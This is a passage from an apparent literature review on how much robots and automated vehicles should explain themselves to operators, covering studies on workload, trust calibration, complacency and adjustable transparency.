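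People may also ask for information and then dislike it. Participants in Hauptman and colleagues' design sessions wanted an AI teammate to show its confidence. Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020) tested a similar feature with 32 people in a Level 3 simulator. A symbol like a phone's signal bars showed the certainty of the car's estimate of the time left before the next takeover. Most participants preferred the display without the symbol, which had no significant effect on trust, frustration or acceptance.

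A colleague can respond to an AI's low confidence in a network change by checking that change, but a passenger who sees that a time estimate is uncertain may only know to stay alert for longer. Passengers might welcome the car's confidence symbol more if it appeared only when the estimate became unreliable.

In another simulator study, Hecht, Kratzert and Bengler (2020) varied how often 33 people had to switch between automated and manual driving. The frequency of these switches affected workload and acceptance. People used and accepted a display that predicted upcoming switches, but it did not remove the harm caused by the interruptions.

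### Which information should change with the car's autonomy

The driving evidence fits the task view best for information that people need in order to act. They need different information depending on whether they must monitor the road, respond to a request or do nothing, and the autonomy level matters because it determines which of these applies. The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of information. It is a design proposal, since no experiment has compared all four across the three levels.

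| Information | Level 2 supervisor | Level 3 fallback driver | Level 4 passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for driving now | Always visible | Always visible | Visible, with a notice before any change |
| Hazards the person may have to handle | Throughout the drive | Before and during a takeover | Optional |
| Time until the next planned takeover | When the car can predict it | Always visible | Only if the trip includes a less automated stretch |
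| Reasons for manoeuvres | Brief, for surprises | Brief, for surprises and takeovers | Brief for surprises, otherwise on request |

The first row matters most when a trip includes several levels. A person who thinks the car is at Level 3 may start reading when it is at Level 2 and they must still watch the road. Naujoks and colleagues therefore want the display to make clear which mode the car is in and what the user must do. Explaining the last lane change would not correct a mistake about the car's level.

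The evidence gives less support to any rule about how explanations should change with autonomy. People asked for them at a level where they had no duty to act, which counts against removing them as autonomy rises. But the clearest safety benefit came in a car with low autonomy, from adding an explanation to a message that seemed harmful by itself. The explanatory display at Level 3 did not make takeovers significantly faster. Designers therefore have more reason to offer explanations for passengers' comfort than to expect them to make takeovers safer.

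### Robots whose operators are not on board

Someone in a car can see the road and feel the car slow down, so the message "Car is braking" adds little to what they will know a moment later. A person operating a rescue robot from another building may have only a camera image, and a report that the robot has stopped could be the most useful message it sends. Koo and colleagues' poor result for what-information should therefore not discourage designers from having a remote robot report its actions.

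Passengers may also want reasons for the car's decisions because a mistake could injure them. The operator of a warehouse robot may be content to know that the boxes will arrive on time, so the wish for reasons at Level 4 may be weaker among operators at a safe distance from the robot.

Most participants in these driving studies already knew how to drive. A licensed driver understands "Obstacle ahead" immediately and knows several ways to respond. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot might need to be told what the obstacle is, why the robot can't pass it and what the options are. They may also have longer to think, because many robots can stop safely and wait, which a car in motorway traffic often can't.

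One person usually supervises one car, but a remote operator may be responsible for several robots. A spoken update about every manoeuvre might suit a passenger, but an operator might not be able to understand six robots giving such updates at once. The operator would first need to know which robot needs attention, and could then request an explanation of that robot's behaviour.

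## What extra information costs in attention and workload

Supporters of less information assume that added reasons tax the operator, and the driving studies gave them mixed support.

Reading a robot's reason for an action takes time and can draw the operator's eyes away from the robot or from other work. It can also make the job feel harder and change how long the operator takes to decide. But the reason may save the operator the work of checking what the robot has done, so one of these burdens can rise while another falls.

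### When a reason saves more time than it takes

In a hypothetical example, an operator takes 2 seconds to read a robot's reason for an action, and knowing the reason shortens a check of that action from 10 seconds to 4. Reading the reason saves 4 seconds when the operator checks the action, since reading and checking together take 6 seconds. If the operator would have let the action pass unchecked, reading the reason adds 2 seconds of work.

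More generally, suppose reading a reason takes *r* seconds and saves *s* seconds on each check, and the operator checks a share *p* of the robot's actions. Reasons then change the average time per action by *r* − *ps* seconds. In the example this is 2 − 6*p*, so reasons save time only if the operator checks more than a third of the actions.

The share of actions an operator checks may depend on the robot's autonomy. When given the robot's reasons, an operator who has to approve every action, and checks each one, saves 4 seconds per action, while a supervisor who checks one action in ten loses 1.4 seconds per action. This would support telling operators less at high autonomy, but only if the supervisor reads the reasons for actions they don't check. People can easily ignore text on a screen, but speech is harder to ignore.

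### Checking advice about uncrewed vehicles

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 193 people each make 120 choices between two uncrewed vehicles. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as thunderstorms, changed these figures. A decision aid recommended one vehicle. Participants had to accept or reject the recommendation and judge whether the aid's information was accurate.

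With "medium" transparency, people saw the aid's final score for each vehicle on each of the three points. With "high" transparency, they also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Suppose a storm added 14 minutes to a journey and the aid counted only 10. People using the medium display would see a wrong total and could catch the error only by redoing the sum, while those using the high display could compare the aid's 10 with the 14 on the map.

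The high display contained more information, but people using it reached a correct decision in an average of 13.5 seconds, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 3 to 6 seconds. Their average workload was also lower, at 53.0 points out of 100 compared with 57.6, though that difference is less certain, with an interval of about 0.4 to 8.8 points.

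The task suited detailed explanations because people had to check the aid's figures every time (*p* = 1 in the formula above). The medium display already gave part of the aid's reasoning, so the experiment compared a partial explanation with a fuller one and had no condition without an explanation.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, started from a less detailed display. Each of their 131 students made 100 choices with a display that showed only how much weight the automated aid gave to each point, and 100 with a display that also showed its calculations. The fuller display slightly reduced both the average time for a correct decision, from 11.67 to 10.68 seconds, and workload, from 4.52 to 4.24 on a ten-point scale.

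In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, people accepted an aid's correct advice more often with the fuller display, about 91% of the time instead of 86%. They rejected wrong advice about equally often with both displays (73% and 72%), and the fuller display made them more inclined to agree with the aid in general. The paper overstates these results when it says that transparency affected every outcome measured.

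People who agree more readily can decide faster by checking less. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found some evidence of this. More transparency led people to verify the automation less and removed the extra time they took over high-risk decisions, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate or change their workload. Checking less is a benefit if people still catch the errors that matter. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment they caught about as many as before, so saving time doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy.

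### Why a partial explanation can cost the most

A later experiment included people who received no explanatory information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) divided 142 students among three displays for a similar vehicle task. The table gives the average time for a correct decision and the average workload out of 100.

| Added information | Decision time (seconds) | Workload |
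|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 51.3 |
| Medium (final scores) | 19.9 | 59.3 |
| High (scores and calculations) | 15.7 | 52.9 |

The high display was again about 4 seconds faster than the medium one. It was about 1.5 seconds slower than no added information, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Whether "more transparency" saves time therefore depends on the baseline.

The medium display clearly took the most effort to use. It gave people scores to check without the figures they needed to check them. A robot that reports "route B scores higher" may burden its operator in the same way, whereas the operator can check "route B avoids the flooded bridge" against the map. Shortening an explanation can therefore add to the operator's workload if it removes the details that make the explanation easy to check.

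The group without added information also had less to do. Everyone else had to judge after each choice whether the information was accurate, and probably started making that judgement while choosing a vehicle. Participants in the study by Tatasciore and colleagues did not have to judge the information separately, which may be why the fuller display saved them time even compared with a very simple one.

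All these displays used bars and symbols, whereas some earlier experiments had used long text. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that this is why the extra detail was easy to take in. Their students also had 35 minutes of training, so an operator seeing such a display for the first time might well be slower.

### Information that people have to listen to

Added information had the opposite effect on workload in Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*. Forty-five people played a fishing game that stood in for work aboard a US Navy patrol aircraft. Players communicated with the drones by voice. Three drones reported on the fish in their areas, and two others took orders to move, drop a line or use a net.

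The researchers assigned 14 people to low transparency, 16 to medium and 15 to high. When a drone could not drop its line, the low version showed only "Error." The medium version showed the type of error, and the high version added the cause, such as running out of a particular bait. Medium transparency also showed where each message came from.

People reported higher workload with high transparency than with low (p = 0.014). They found the task more mentally demanding and felt more pressed for time. Bond and colleagues do not give average scores, so the increase in points is unknown, but transparency level accounted for about 18% of the variation in workload between people. The extra information did not significantly improve fishing performance or situation awareness.

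Bond and colleagues blame the constant stream of long spoken reports, which participants had to follow while waiting for a gap in which to give an order. This seems likely, since listening competed directly with speaking. In the Level 3 driving simulator, by contrast, speech helped people whose eyes were busy with another task. The search-and-rescue robot added its reasons to messages that people were already reading, and this caused no measurable increase in workload. A reason may therefore add little workload if it arrives through a channel that the operator isn't using for something else.

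The game was also so hard that participants rarely caught all the fish on their list, so they may have had no attention left for extra information. The result is a good reason to keep spoken reports short when the operator is busy, but it doesn't show that reporting the cause of an error is useless. A player who hears "Out of spotted bait" knows to choose another bait, without having to work out what went wrong as they would after hearing only "Error".

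### Simple and detailed feedback from a shared-control arm

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared speech with a visual display directly. Twenty-five people used a joystick to steer a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm combined two commands:

motion = (1 − *α*) × person's command + *α* × robot's command

The weight of the robot's command, *α*, lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the robot becomes more confident in its guess about the person's goal. At *α* = 0.7, for example, the robot's command has a weight of 70%, so a wrong guess can pull the arm away from the object the person wants.

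The researchers kept this control method the same and changed only the robot's feedback. "Sparse" feedback named or highlighted the robot's best guess. "Rich" feedback also gave its confidence in the alternatives, for example 60% for a bottle and 40% for a cup. Both came in visual and spoken versions, and participants also tried the arm with no feedback and without any assistance.

All four kinds of feedback made the robot's guess match the person's goal more of the time and change less often. The four did not differ significantly on either measure. Knowing the robot's current guess was enough for people to correct it, and the extra detail did not measurably improve coordination.

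People's preferences changed with the task. The table shows how many people preferred each version when shelving groceries and when sorting recycling from a more cluttered tabletop.

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse visual | 6 | 12 |
| Rich visual | 13 | 4 |
| Sparse spoken | 3 | 4 |
| Rich spoken | 0 | 2 |
| No feedback | 3 | 3 |

Participants in Hauptman and colleagues' design sessions expected to want more explanation as a task became more complex. Here, people moved towards the simpler display in the more complex task. The rich display put a label and a number on every candidate object, so the screen became cluttered when the table was. One participant liked the confidence numbers during shelving but did not look at them during sorting. People might have preferred an explanation of the one uncertain choice to numbers for everything.

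Rich speech was unpopular in both tasks, even though the robot mentioned only objects in which it had more than 40% confidence, so at most two per message. One participant found it so distracting that they couldn't concentrate. A person can glance at a number on a screen at any time, but a spoken message can be out of date before it ends if the robot changes its guess.

Belsare and colleagues infer overload from such comments and the preferences, which is weaker evidence than a workload score. The rich feedback also gave confidence levels rather than reasons. A reason such as "I think you want the bottle because you moved the joystick left" might have been more or less distracting than two percentages.

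### What 17 experiments found about workload

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on safety-critical work, more than half of them military. Workload rose with transparency in only two. In the others that reported workload, it stayed about the same or fell.

In one of the two studies, people supervised a simple robot following a track. Their workload scores rose mainly on the question about physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. In the other, an eye-tracking study, people watched a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They fixated on the display for longer when it showed the robot's motives, predictions and uncertainty. A second eye-tracking study, in which people judged plans for several uncrewed vehicles, found no such difference.

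Longer fixations show that people were taking in more from the display, but not whether they found the work harder or missed anything elsewhere. Users of the table-laying arm faced a similar trade-off because they had to look away from the moving arm to read its messages.

The review's main contrast is between three roles for the operator:

- In six experiments, people answered proposals, such as a suggested route for an aircraft. None found a change in workload, and more transparency generally helped people tell good proposals from bad ones. Response times were mixed: slower in one experiment, faster in two and unchanged in another.
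- In five experiments, people supervised a system and could step in. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance and to reduce workload, with some exceptions.
- In six experiments, people only monitored. Most of these did not measure performance, and the findings on workload were mixed.

These roles roughly follow the autonomy level, since a system that makes proposals leaves more decisions to the operator. Both increases in workload came from experiments in which people supervised or monitored, which fits the view that operators should get less information at high autonomy. But the pattern could be due to chance, since two increases placed at random among the 17 experiments would both fall outside the six proposal experiments about 40% of the time. Some people who supervised or monitored also reported lower workload with more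 information, including those who flew alongside an automated wingman that told them how it intended to help.

A count of significant results can also miss real increases in workload. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and the smallest could easily have failed to detect a moderate increase. Twelve of the 17 used students or other non-experts. The benefits of transparency are also uncertain. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

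### When the cost appears as missed events

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) came closer to comparing autonomy levels, using experiments in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In the first two experiments, licensed operators ran the plant with automation that controlled individual components. Information about what the automation was doing appeared beside those components, and in one experiment it was also spoken. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, this information reduced workload and helped operators respond faster.

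In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant by itself while operators watched and stepped in when necessary. Separate displays of the agent's activities did not change the workload operators reported, but with these displays they noticed fewer irregularities in the plant and checked its systems less.

Operators can look at the wrong screen without feeling any busier, so a workload questionnaire would probably miss this cost. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara (2017) saw a related pattern in five early studies, where transparency did not seem to affect workload or response time, but additional information sometimes made performance worse.

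The nuclear experiments do not show that the higher autonomy level caused the problem, because the information also moved from the main displays to separate ones. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may have struggled to follow the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. Showing the agent's activities beside the equipment they affected might have avoided the problem while keeping the information.

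### Experiments that vary both autonomy and information

Tatasciore and colleagues, Bond and colleagues, and Belsare and colleagues did not test added information at different autonomy levels, so their experiments can't show whether its effect on attention and workload changes with autonomy. The same is true of Gegoff and colleagues' first experiment, which varied how reliable the aid was, not how much the aid did. In *Robot Health Indicator* (2023), operators could change the robot's autonomy level, and a visual cue about the robot's condition did not significantly change their workload. However, the study compared workload with and without the cue, not across autonomy levels.

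Gegoff and colleagues' second experiment varied something close to autonomy by having each student make half of the choices with a recommendation and half without. A system that recommends a vehicle does more of the deciding than one that only analyses the figures, although the person makes the final choice in both cases.

Added information slowed people by 0.78 standard deviations when the system made no recommendations and by 0.46 when it did. It improved the accuracy of their choices only when they had a recommendation. But the interactions between information and recommendations were not statistically significant (p = 0.09 for time, 0.21 for workload and 0.28 for accuracy). The results don't support the idea that information slows people more or adds more to their workload as automation takes over decisions, but they don't rule it out for a system that acts alone.

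In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators handle four simulated cockpit tasks at once: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks. When the computer estimated that an aviator was overloaded, it either suggested automating a task or took one over on its own. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered these changes, in effect explaining them.

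The table gives the aviators' average workload ratings out of 100.

| | Without panel | With panel | Effect of panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation suggests | 61.8 | 59.9 | −1.9 |
| Automation acts | 61.1 | 62.2 | +1.1 |

The panel seemed to reduce workload slightly when the automation asked and to increase it slightly when the automation acted. But the two effects differed by only 3 points, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.32 after correction for the number of measures).

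Vogl and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the panel increased workload, and they recommend leaving such information out by default. They base this on a combined analysis of ten measures, including task scores, pupil size and heart rate. Only two of the ten differed significantly on their own: how efficiently aviators handled several tasks at once and how well they responded to the warning lights. Vogl and colleagues write that the panel made both worse, but the published average scores are better with the panel. The combined analysis also used principal components, which condense several measures into fewer scores whose direction is arbitrary, so it can show that two conditions differ without showing which was harder.

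Eye tracking showed that aviators looked back less often at the target-tracking task and the fuel tanks when they had the panel. For the fuel tanks, the average number of looks back fell from 2.59 to 2.13 when the automation acted alone, but only from 2.24 to 2.14 when it made suggestions. The difference between these two drops was significant after correction (p = 0.042), but a similar difference for the target-tracking task was not (p = 0.096).

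So the panel may have taken more attention from other work when the automation was more autonomous, even though the aviators did not report a significant change in workload. One possible reason is that aviators who received suggestions already had to watch the switches, so they looked at other work less often even without the panel. Fuel management did not get significantly worse with the panel, so the lost attention may not have mattered much in a ten-minute session.

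This interaction needs to be repeated before anyone bases a rule on it, because the study had 24 participants and the text of its report conflicts with the averages elsewhere. Still, like the nuclear experiment, it suggests that when automation acts without the operator's approval, the reasons for its actions should appear close to what the operator is already watching.

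## Whether explanations make trust higher or better placed

An explanation may be worth the operator's time if it helps them judge when to trust the robot. Researchers often test this by checking whether people trust a robot more after it gives an explanation, but higher trust is an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

In Kox and colleagues' simulated mission, the robot gave a plausible-sounding reason for its detour, but for half the participants quicksand in the riverbed made the mission fail. If the robot had changed course without explanation, an operator who could veto the detour might have been alarmed and ordered it back to the bridge, which would have saved the mission. After hearing the reason, the same operator might have let the robot continue. The explanation would then have raised trust and led the operator to accept a mistake.

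### Accepting more suggestions or better ones

One measure of well-placed trust is the gap between how often an operator accepts a robot's right suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones. An operator who accepts 90% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones has a gap of 60 percentage points. If explanations raise these rates to 95% and 60%, the operator trusts the robot more, but the gap shrinks to 35 points.

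Getting an operator to accept more suggestions, right and wrong alike, can still help if the robot is usually right. Suppose it is right a share *r* of the time, and accepting a wrong suggestion does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Raising the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions by the same amount is then worthwhile if *r* is greater than *k*(1 − *r*). For a robot that is right two times out of three, *k* has to be less than 2. A persuasive explanation could therefore help someone choosing between two corridors in a warehouse but harm someone choosing between two roads that may be mined.

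A trust questionnaire can't distinguish trust that is better placed from trust that is merely higher, because no score on it corresponds to a robot that is right two-thirds of the time. Researchers also have to look at what people accept and reject.

### Giving a reason for each new route

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on complacency, which here means accepting a machine's suggestions without enough checking. In the first, 60 people with an average age of 21 supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle. The researchers excluded three others who fell asleep. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested a new route six times in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. RoboLeader needed the person's approval to change the route, which is level 5 on the ten-point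 autonomy scale.

A map showed possible hazards on the current route, and messages from a commander indicated whether each hazard was real or had cleared. The map and messages were enough to judge every suggestion from RoboLeader, but people also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions. Three groups of 20 people each used a different version of RoboLeader. The first version only recommended a route change, and the second also named the hazard, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third added the age of the report about the hazard, such as one hour or six.

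The acceptance rates below are the average counts divided by the number of right and wrong suggestions. Trust scores could range from 12 to 84.

| RoboLeader's message | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Gap (points) | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 39 | 58.6 |
| With reason | 91% | 19% | 72 | 54.4 |
| With reason and report's age | 94% | 44% | 50 | 61.6 |

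Without a reason, people accepted about half of the wrong suggestions. A reason that named the hazard cut this to 19% (p = 0.001) and barely changed how many right suggestions they accepted. Adding the report's age raised the share of wrong suggestions accepted back to 44%, significantly more than with the reason alone (p = 0.016).

The reason helped even though the hazard it named was already on the map. It may have worked as a reminder, since someone who has just read "potential IED" knows which of the commander's messages to recall. The obvious reasons that seemed useless in the table-laying experiment might therefore be more useful to someone who has to approve each action while busy with other work.

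Wright and colleagues suggest that the report's age created ambiguity, which encouraged people to defer to the agent. They had not told participants how to use the age, so participants had to work out for themselves that a six-hour-old report should carry less weight than a message the commander has just sent. Alternatively, the extra detail may have made RoboLeader seem better informed. The group that saw this detail reported the highest trust, significantly higher than the group that saw only the hazard (p = 0.029). Training some people to discount old reports would help separate these explanations.

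The people who were best at telling right suggestions from wrong ones also reported the least trust, although their trust score was not significantly lower than that of people who saw no reasons. From the questionnaire alone, a researcher might have concluded that giving the reason did not help and that the version with the report's age was the best of the three.

Some participants who wrongly accepted the agent's proposal may not have been complacent. The researchers had told them that the proposed route was at least as safe as the current one, so a person who was unsure risked little by accepting. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that people may defer to an agent because they know they lack the information to overrule it. The agent's stated reason may have given some participants the confidence to stay on their route, rather than making careless participants more careful.

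The researchers also treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but this measure conflicts with the acceptance rates. People who saw only the hazard accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, yet when they did accept one, they took an average of 6.1 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds in the other two groups.

### When the map showed both routes

In the second experiment, another 60 people did the same task with a map that also showed hazards on the proposed route. RoboLeader's reasons were longer because they listed every hazard and its weight in the decision (high, medium or low). The autonomy level was the same.

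| RoboLeader's message | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Gap (points) | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 69% | 17% | 52 | 51.0 |
| With reasons | 68% | 15% | 53 | 51.8 |
| With reasons and reports' ages | 74% | 25% | 49 | 52.0 |

The reasons had no significant effect on trust or on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. People who saw only the recommendation already rejected five out of six wrong suggestions, which left little room for improvement. They also took 10.9 seconds over each decision, compared with 7.6 seconds for the equivalent group in the first experiment, although RoboLeader's message was just as short. They probably checked each suggestion without prompting from the agent because they had hazards to compare on two routes.

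In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) compared the experiments and found that people with the fuller map rejected more suggestions, whether or not they saw reasons for them. Wright concluded that giving operators more information about their surroundings might offset some of the harm from unclear explanations.

The extra caution also led people to reject about 30% of the right suggestions, compared with about 8% in the first experiment. The fuller map reduced misuse of the agent but increased disuse, and people made fewer correct decisions overall. All three groups averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, compared with between 14.1 and 15.7 in the first experiment. Accepting every suggestion would have produced 12. The two experiments used different participants, so this comparison is less secure than those within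 each experiment. The task was also harder in the second experiment, since people had to weigh two sets of hazards.

Wright and colleagues believe that showing the reports' ages encouraged complacency in this experiment too, citing reduced performance and shorter decision times. But the rise in wrong acceptances from 15% to 25% could easily be due to chance, and the group that saw the ages made slightly more correct route decisions than the others. That group did spot fewer threats on the camera feeds, an average of 40 compared with 48 for people who saw reasons without ages (p = 0.052). The evidence that unclear detail restores complacency therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

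Reasons may also help some people more than others. In the second experiment, people who scored as less prone to complacency on a questionnaire rejected more of the wrong suggestions than others did, but only in the two groups that saw reasons. The interaction was not statistically significant, so it should be studied further before it is used to justify giving different operators different messages.

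### Trust in a robot that people only watched

RoboLeader's supervisors had to approve or reject each suggestion, but participants in an earlier US Army study only watched a robot and answered questions about it. In that study, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched a simulated ground vehicle travel with a squad of soldiers along a set path. The students could not stop or redirect it, so from their point of view its autonomy was high throughout.

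The researchers divided the students into three groups of 15. The first group saw icons for the state of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second group also saw coloured zones that marked hazards and favourable areas, such as rough ground or good radio coverage. The third group saw all of this, plus the vehicle's expected state at the end of the route and how certain each zone was. The zones were why-information because they showed what had caused a change in the vehicle's state, but the vehicle did not explain any decisions.

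The table gives average trust before and after the task on a scale from 11 to 77.

| Display | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| Status and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| Status, zones, projections and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

Trust rose only in the group that saw status and zones without projections. The change in trust differed significantly across the groups overall (p = 0.045), but not between any two of them. On a second trust questionnaire, the same group gained a few points while the others barely changed, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.68).

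The two groups with zones finished less than a point apart in trust. They differed mainly in where they started, and the group with projections had the highest trust before the task began, so the results don't show that projections prevent trust from growing. Boyce and colleagues say the study is better treated as a pilot because its groups were small.

The zones did help people understand what had happened. When asked why one of the vehicle's resources had fallen, students who saw the zones scored 86% without projections and 79% with them. Students who saw only the status icons scored 31%. They had no way of knowing the answer and should have said they didn't know.

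The projections may also have distracted people from the zones. When asked which part of the display was useful, 11 of the 15 students who had zones without projections mentioned the zones. Of the 15 who had both, only three mentioned the zones, while 12 mentioned the basic status icons. As with the reports' ages in the convoy task, the added detail may have led people to make less use of the part of the explanation that helped.

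It is impossible to tell whether the extra trust was well placed, because the students made no decisions about the vehicle and had no right suggestions to accept or wrong ones to reject. Trusting it more might have helped them step in at better moments if they had been able to, or it might only have led them to watch the vehicle less closely.

### Trust after a mistake

In a study published in 2019, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human–Robot Interaction*, people's confidence in a robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it was transparent about its reasoning. The U.S. Army describes the study in *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*.

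This is a good result for trust calibration, since an explanation that kept confidence high after an error would obscure useful evidence. But confidence can also fall too far. An operator who happens to see a robot's one error in a thousand trips may start checking everything. An explanation could help by making the distrust more specific. An operator who learns that the robot misread a sign because of mud on its camera can check the camera on wet days and rely on the robot on dry ones. Researchers would miss this benefit if they measured only average confidence, because the operator might report no more trust than before.

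Kox and colleagues also found that a good explanation did not prevent a bad result from lowering trust in the robot. At the end of the mission, participants whose detour had succeeded rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.6 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those whose detour had failed. This gap was twice the remaining benefit of the explanation. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because the participants whose detour succeeded had rated the robot's goodwill towards them higher even before they knew the result.

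The researchers had expected people to forgive a failure more readily if the robot had explained itself, but trust fell by about the same amount either way. They expected this partly because of a study in which people who made an omelette with a humanoid robot preferred an expressive version that made errors to a more efficient one. They suggest the stakes may explain the difference, since a dropped egg only delays an omelette, whereas the failed detour ended the mission.

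People who had heard the reason also had more cause to lower their trust after the failure, because they now knew that the robot had misjudged the riverbed, while those who had followed a silent robot knew only that its route had not worked. If people had used the explanation to calibrate their trust, they should have lost more trust when it proved false and gained more when it proved true. Neither happened, so in this experiment the explanation made trust higher but not better placed.

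### What reasons add, and where autonomy matters

The first convoy experiment gives the clearest evidence of what explanations add, because the comparison group also knew what RoboLeader wanted to do, but not why. Adding the reason made people much better at rejecting wrong suggestions but did not raise the trust they reported. In the search-and-rescue experiment, adding reasons to plain reports did not significantly increase reliance.

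Giving reasons seems more likely to affect reported trust when a robot does something unexpected. In Kox and colleagues' training mission, where the robot followed the plan, participants who heard updates such as "approaching bridge" trusted it no more than those who heard nothing. A difference in trust appeared only after the robot took a detour. Kox and colleagues also cite a comparison of several kinds of explanation for unexpected behaviour, in which those that gave the reason best limited the loss of trust. This supports giving reasons for unexpected actions, but preventing a loss of trust is desirable only if the action was right.

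None of these experiments shows that the effect of reasons on trust changes with the autonomy level. RoboLeader always needed approval, the squad vehicle always travelled without it, and Kox and colleagues' robot always chose the route. The studies also differed in their tasks, messages and trust measures, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of autonomy. Kim and Hinds found an interaction, but it concerned blame rather than trust. Hauptman and colleagues measured trust, but their experiment was too small to establish whether the effect depends on autonomy.

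Autonomy may still affect complacency. Wright and colleagues describe earlier work in which giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve people's performance, and the highest level sometimes made it worse. They suspect complacency but could not confirm it. If complacency is the cause, explanations might be more valuable at high autonomy because operators check less on their own, but also less effective because an operator who has stopped checking may not read them.

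The autonomy level also limits what an operator can do with well-placed trust. When a robot has to ask for approval, its explanation can expose a mistake before the robot makes it. If the operator can only interrupt, the explanation has to arrive early enough for them to notice the problem and press stop. If the operator can't stop the robot, they can use the explanation only to decide whether to give it the same job again.

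## How a robot can adjust what it tells the operator

Adjustable transparency lets the amount or kind of information a robot gives its operator change during use. An operator who is about to approve a robot's route can use the robot's reason for choosing it. An hour later, the robot may be driving itself while the same operator watches three other robots, and such reasons could be a distraction. Belsare and colleagues recommend that robots adjust their feedback to their own uncertainty, the complexity of the task and the user's behaviour.

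The table compares four ways to do this.

| Design | What the robot senses | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairing | Its own autonomy level | The kind of message it gives at that level | It treats safe and dangerous tasks alike |
| Detail on request | The operator's questions | How much it adds to a short message | The operator doesn't know there is anything to ask |
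| Event rules | Obstacles, faults or time running out | When it speaks and how much it says | It misses the event, or nobody wrote a rule for it |
| Operator model | The operator's choices, response times or bodily signals | The level of detail, according to what it expects to help | It misreads the operator |

### Matching messages to the autonomy level

Pairing each level of autonomy with a fixed amount of information is the easiest design to build and to learn. The Ben-Gurion group, for example, advises giving more information at low autonomy and less at high autonomy. But at high autonomy, a robot arm that followed this advice would tell the operator as little when carrying hot soup as when carrying forks, even though the soup is riskier to carry.

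In the master's thesis *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Delft University of Technology, 2022), Kap came close to testing a fixed pairing of explanation style and level of autonomy. In a simulated search for survivors, a robot acted alone, gave advice or asked for it, depending partly on its confidence. Kap wanted to match an explanation style to each case, and asked 21 people to rank five styles.

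On average, they ranked the same style highest in all three cases. This style named the fact that mattered most to the decision, such as a small obstacle blocking an entrance. The result is modest evidence against changing the style of explanation with the robot's autonomy. It also meant that Kap could not give the "adaptive" robot a different top-ranked style for each case, so the robot alternated between the two highest-ranked styles for each case. The second-ranked style compared the robot's action with an alternative when the robot acted alone, and stated the robot's confidence when it gave or asked for advice.

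Forty-six students and recent graduates then led a simulated rescue, half with the adaptive robot and half with one that chose its styles at random.

| Measure | Random styles | Adaptive styles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | 0.016 |
| Understanding of the robot (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | 0.006 |
| Survivors rescued | 34.4% | 36.2% | 0.43 |
| Times people followed its advice | 6.17 | 4.70 | 0.038 |

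People reported more trust in the adaptive robot but followed its advice less often, and they did not rescue significantly more survivors. Kap suggests they understood the robot better and so made more of their own decisions. That would be an improvement if they rejected mainly bad advice, but the thesis does not separate good advice from bad.

Kap suggests that the adaptive robot may have earned more trust because its explanations were more consistent. That robot also used only styles that people had ranked highly. A robot that always used the top-ranked style might have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that adapting the explanations helped.

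### Letting the operator ask for more

A robot that gives detail on request can suit both a novice who wants every reason and an expert who wants none. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, tried this with a robot arm that sorted cubes onto shelves. They arranged two faults, a cube that was not in the robot's database and a cube that the arm could not reach.

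When a fault occurred, the robot reported only "Error occurred". If the user typed a question about what was wrong, the robot named the action it couldn't complete. If the user asked why, it gave the cause and the remedy, such as swapping the cube. The answer to "why" was brief in one version, while the other version also repeated the action the robot couldn't complete.

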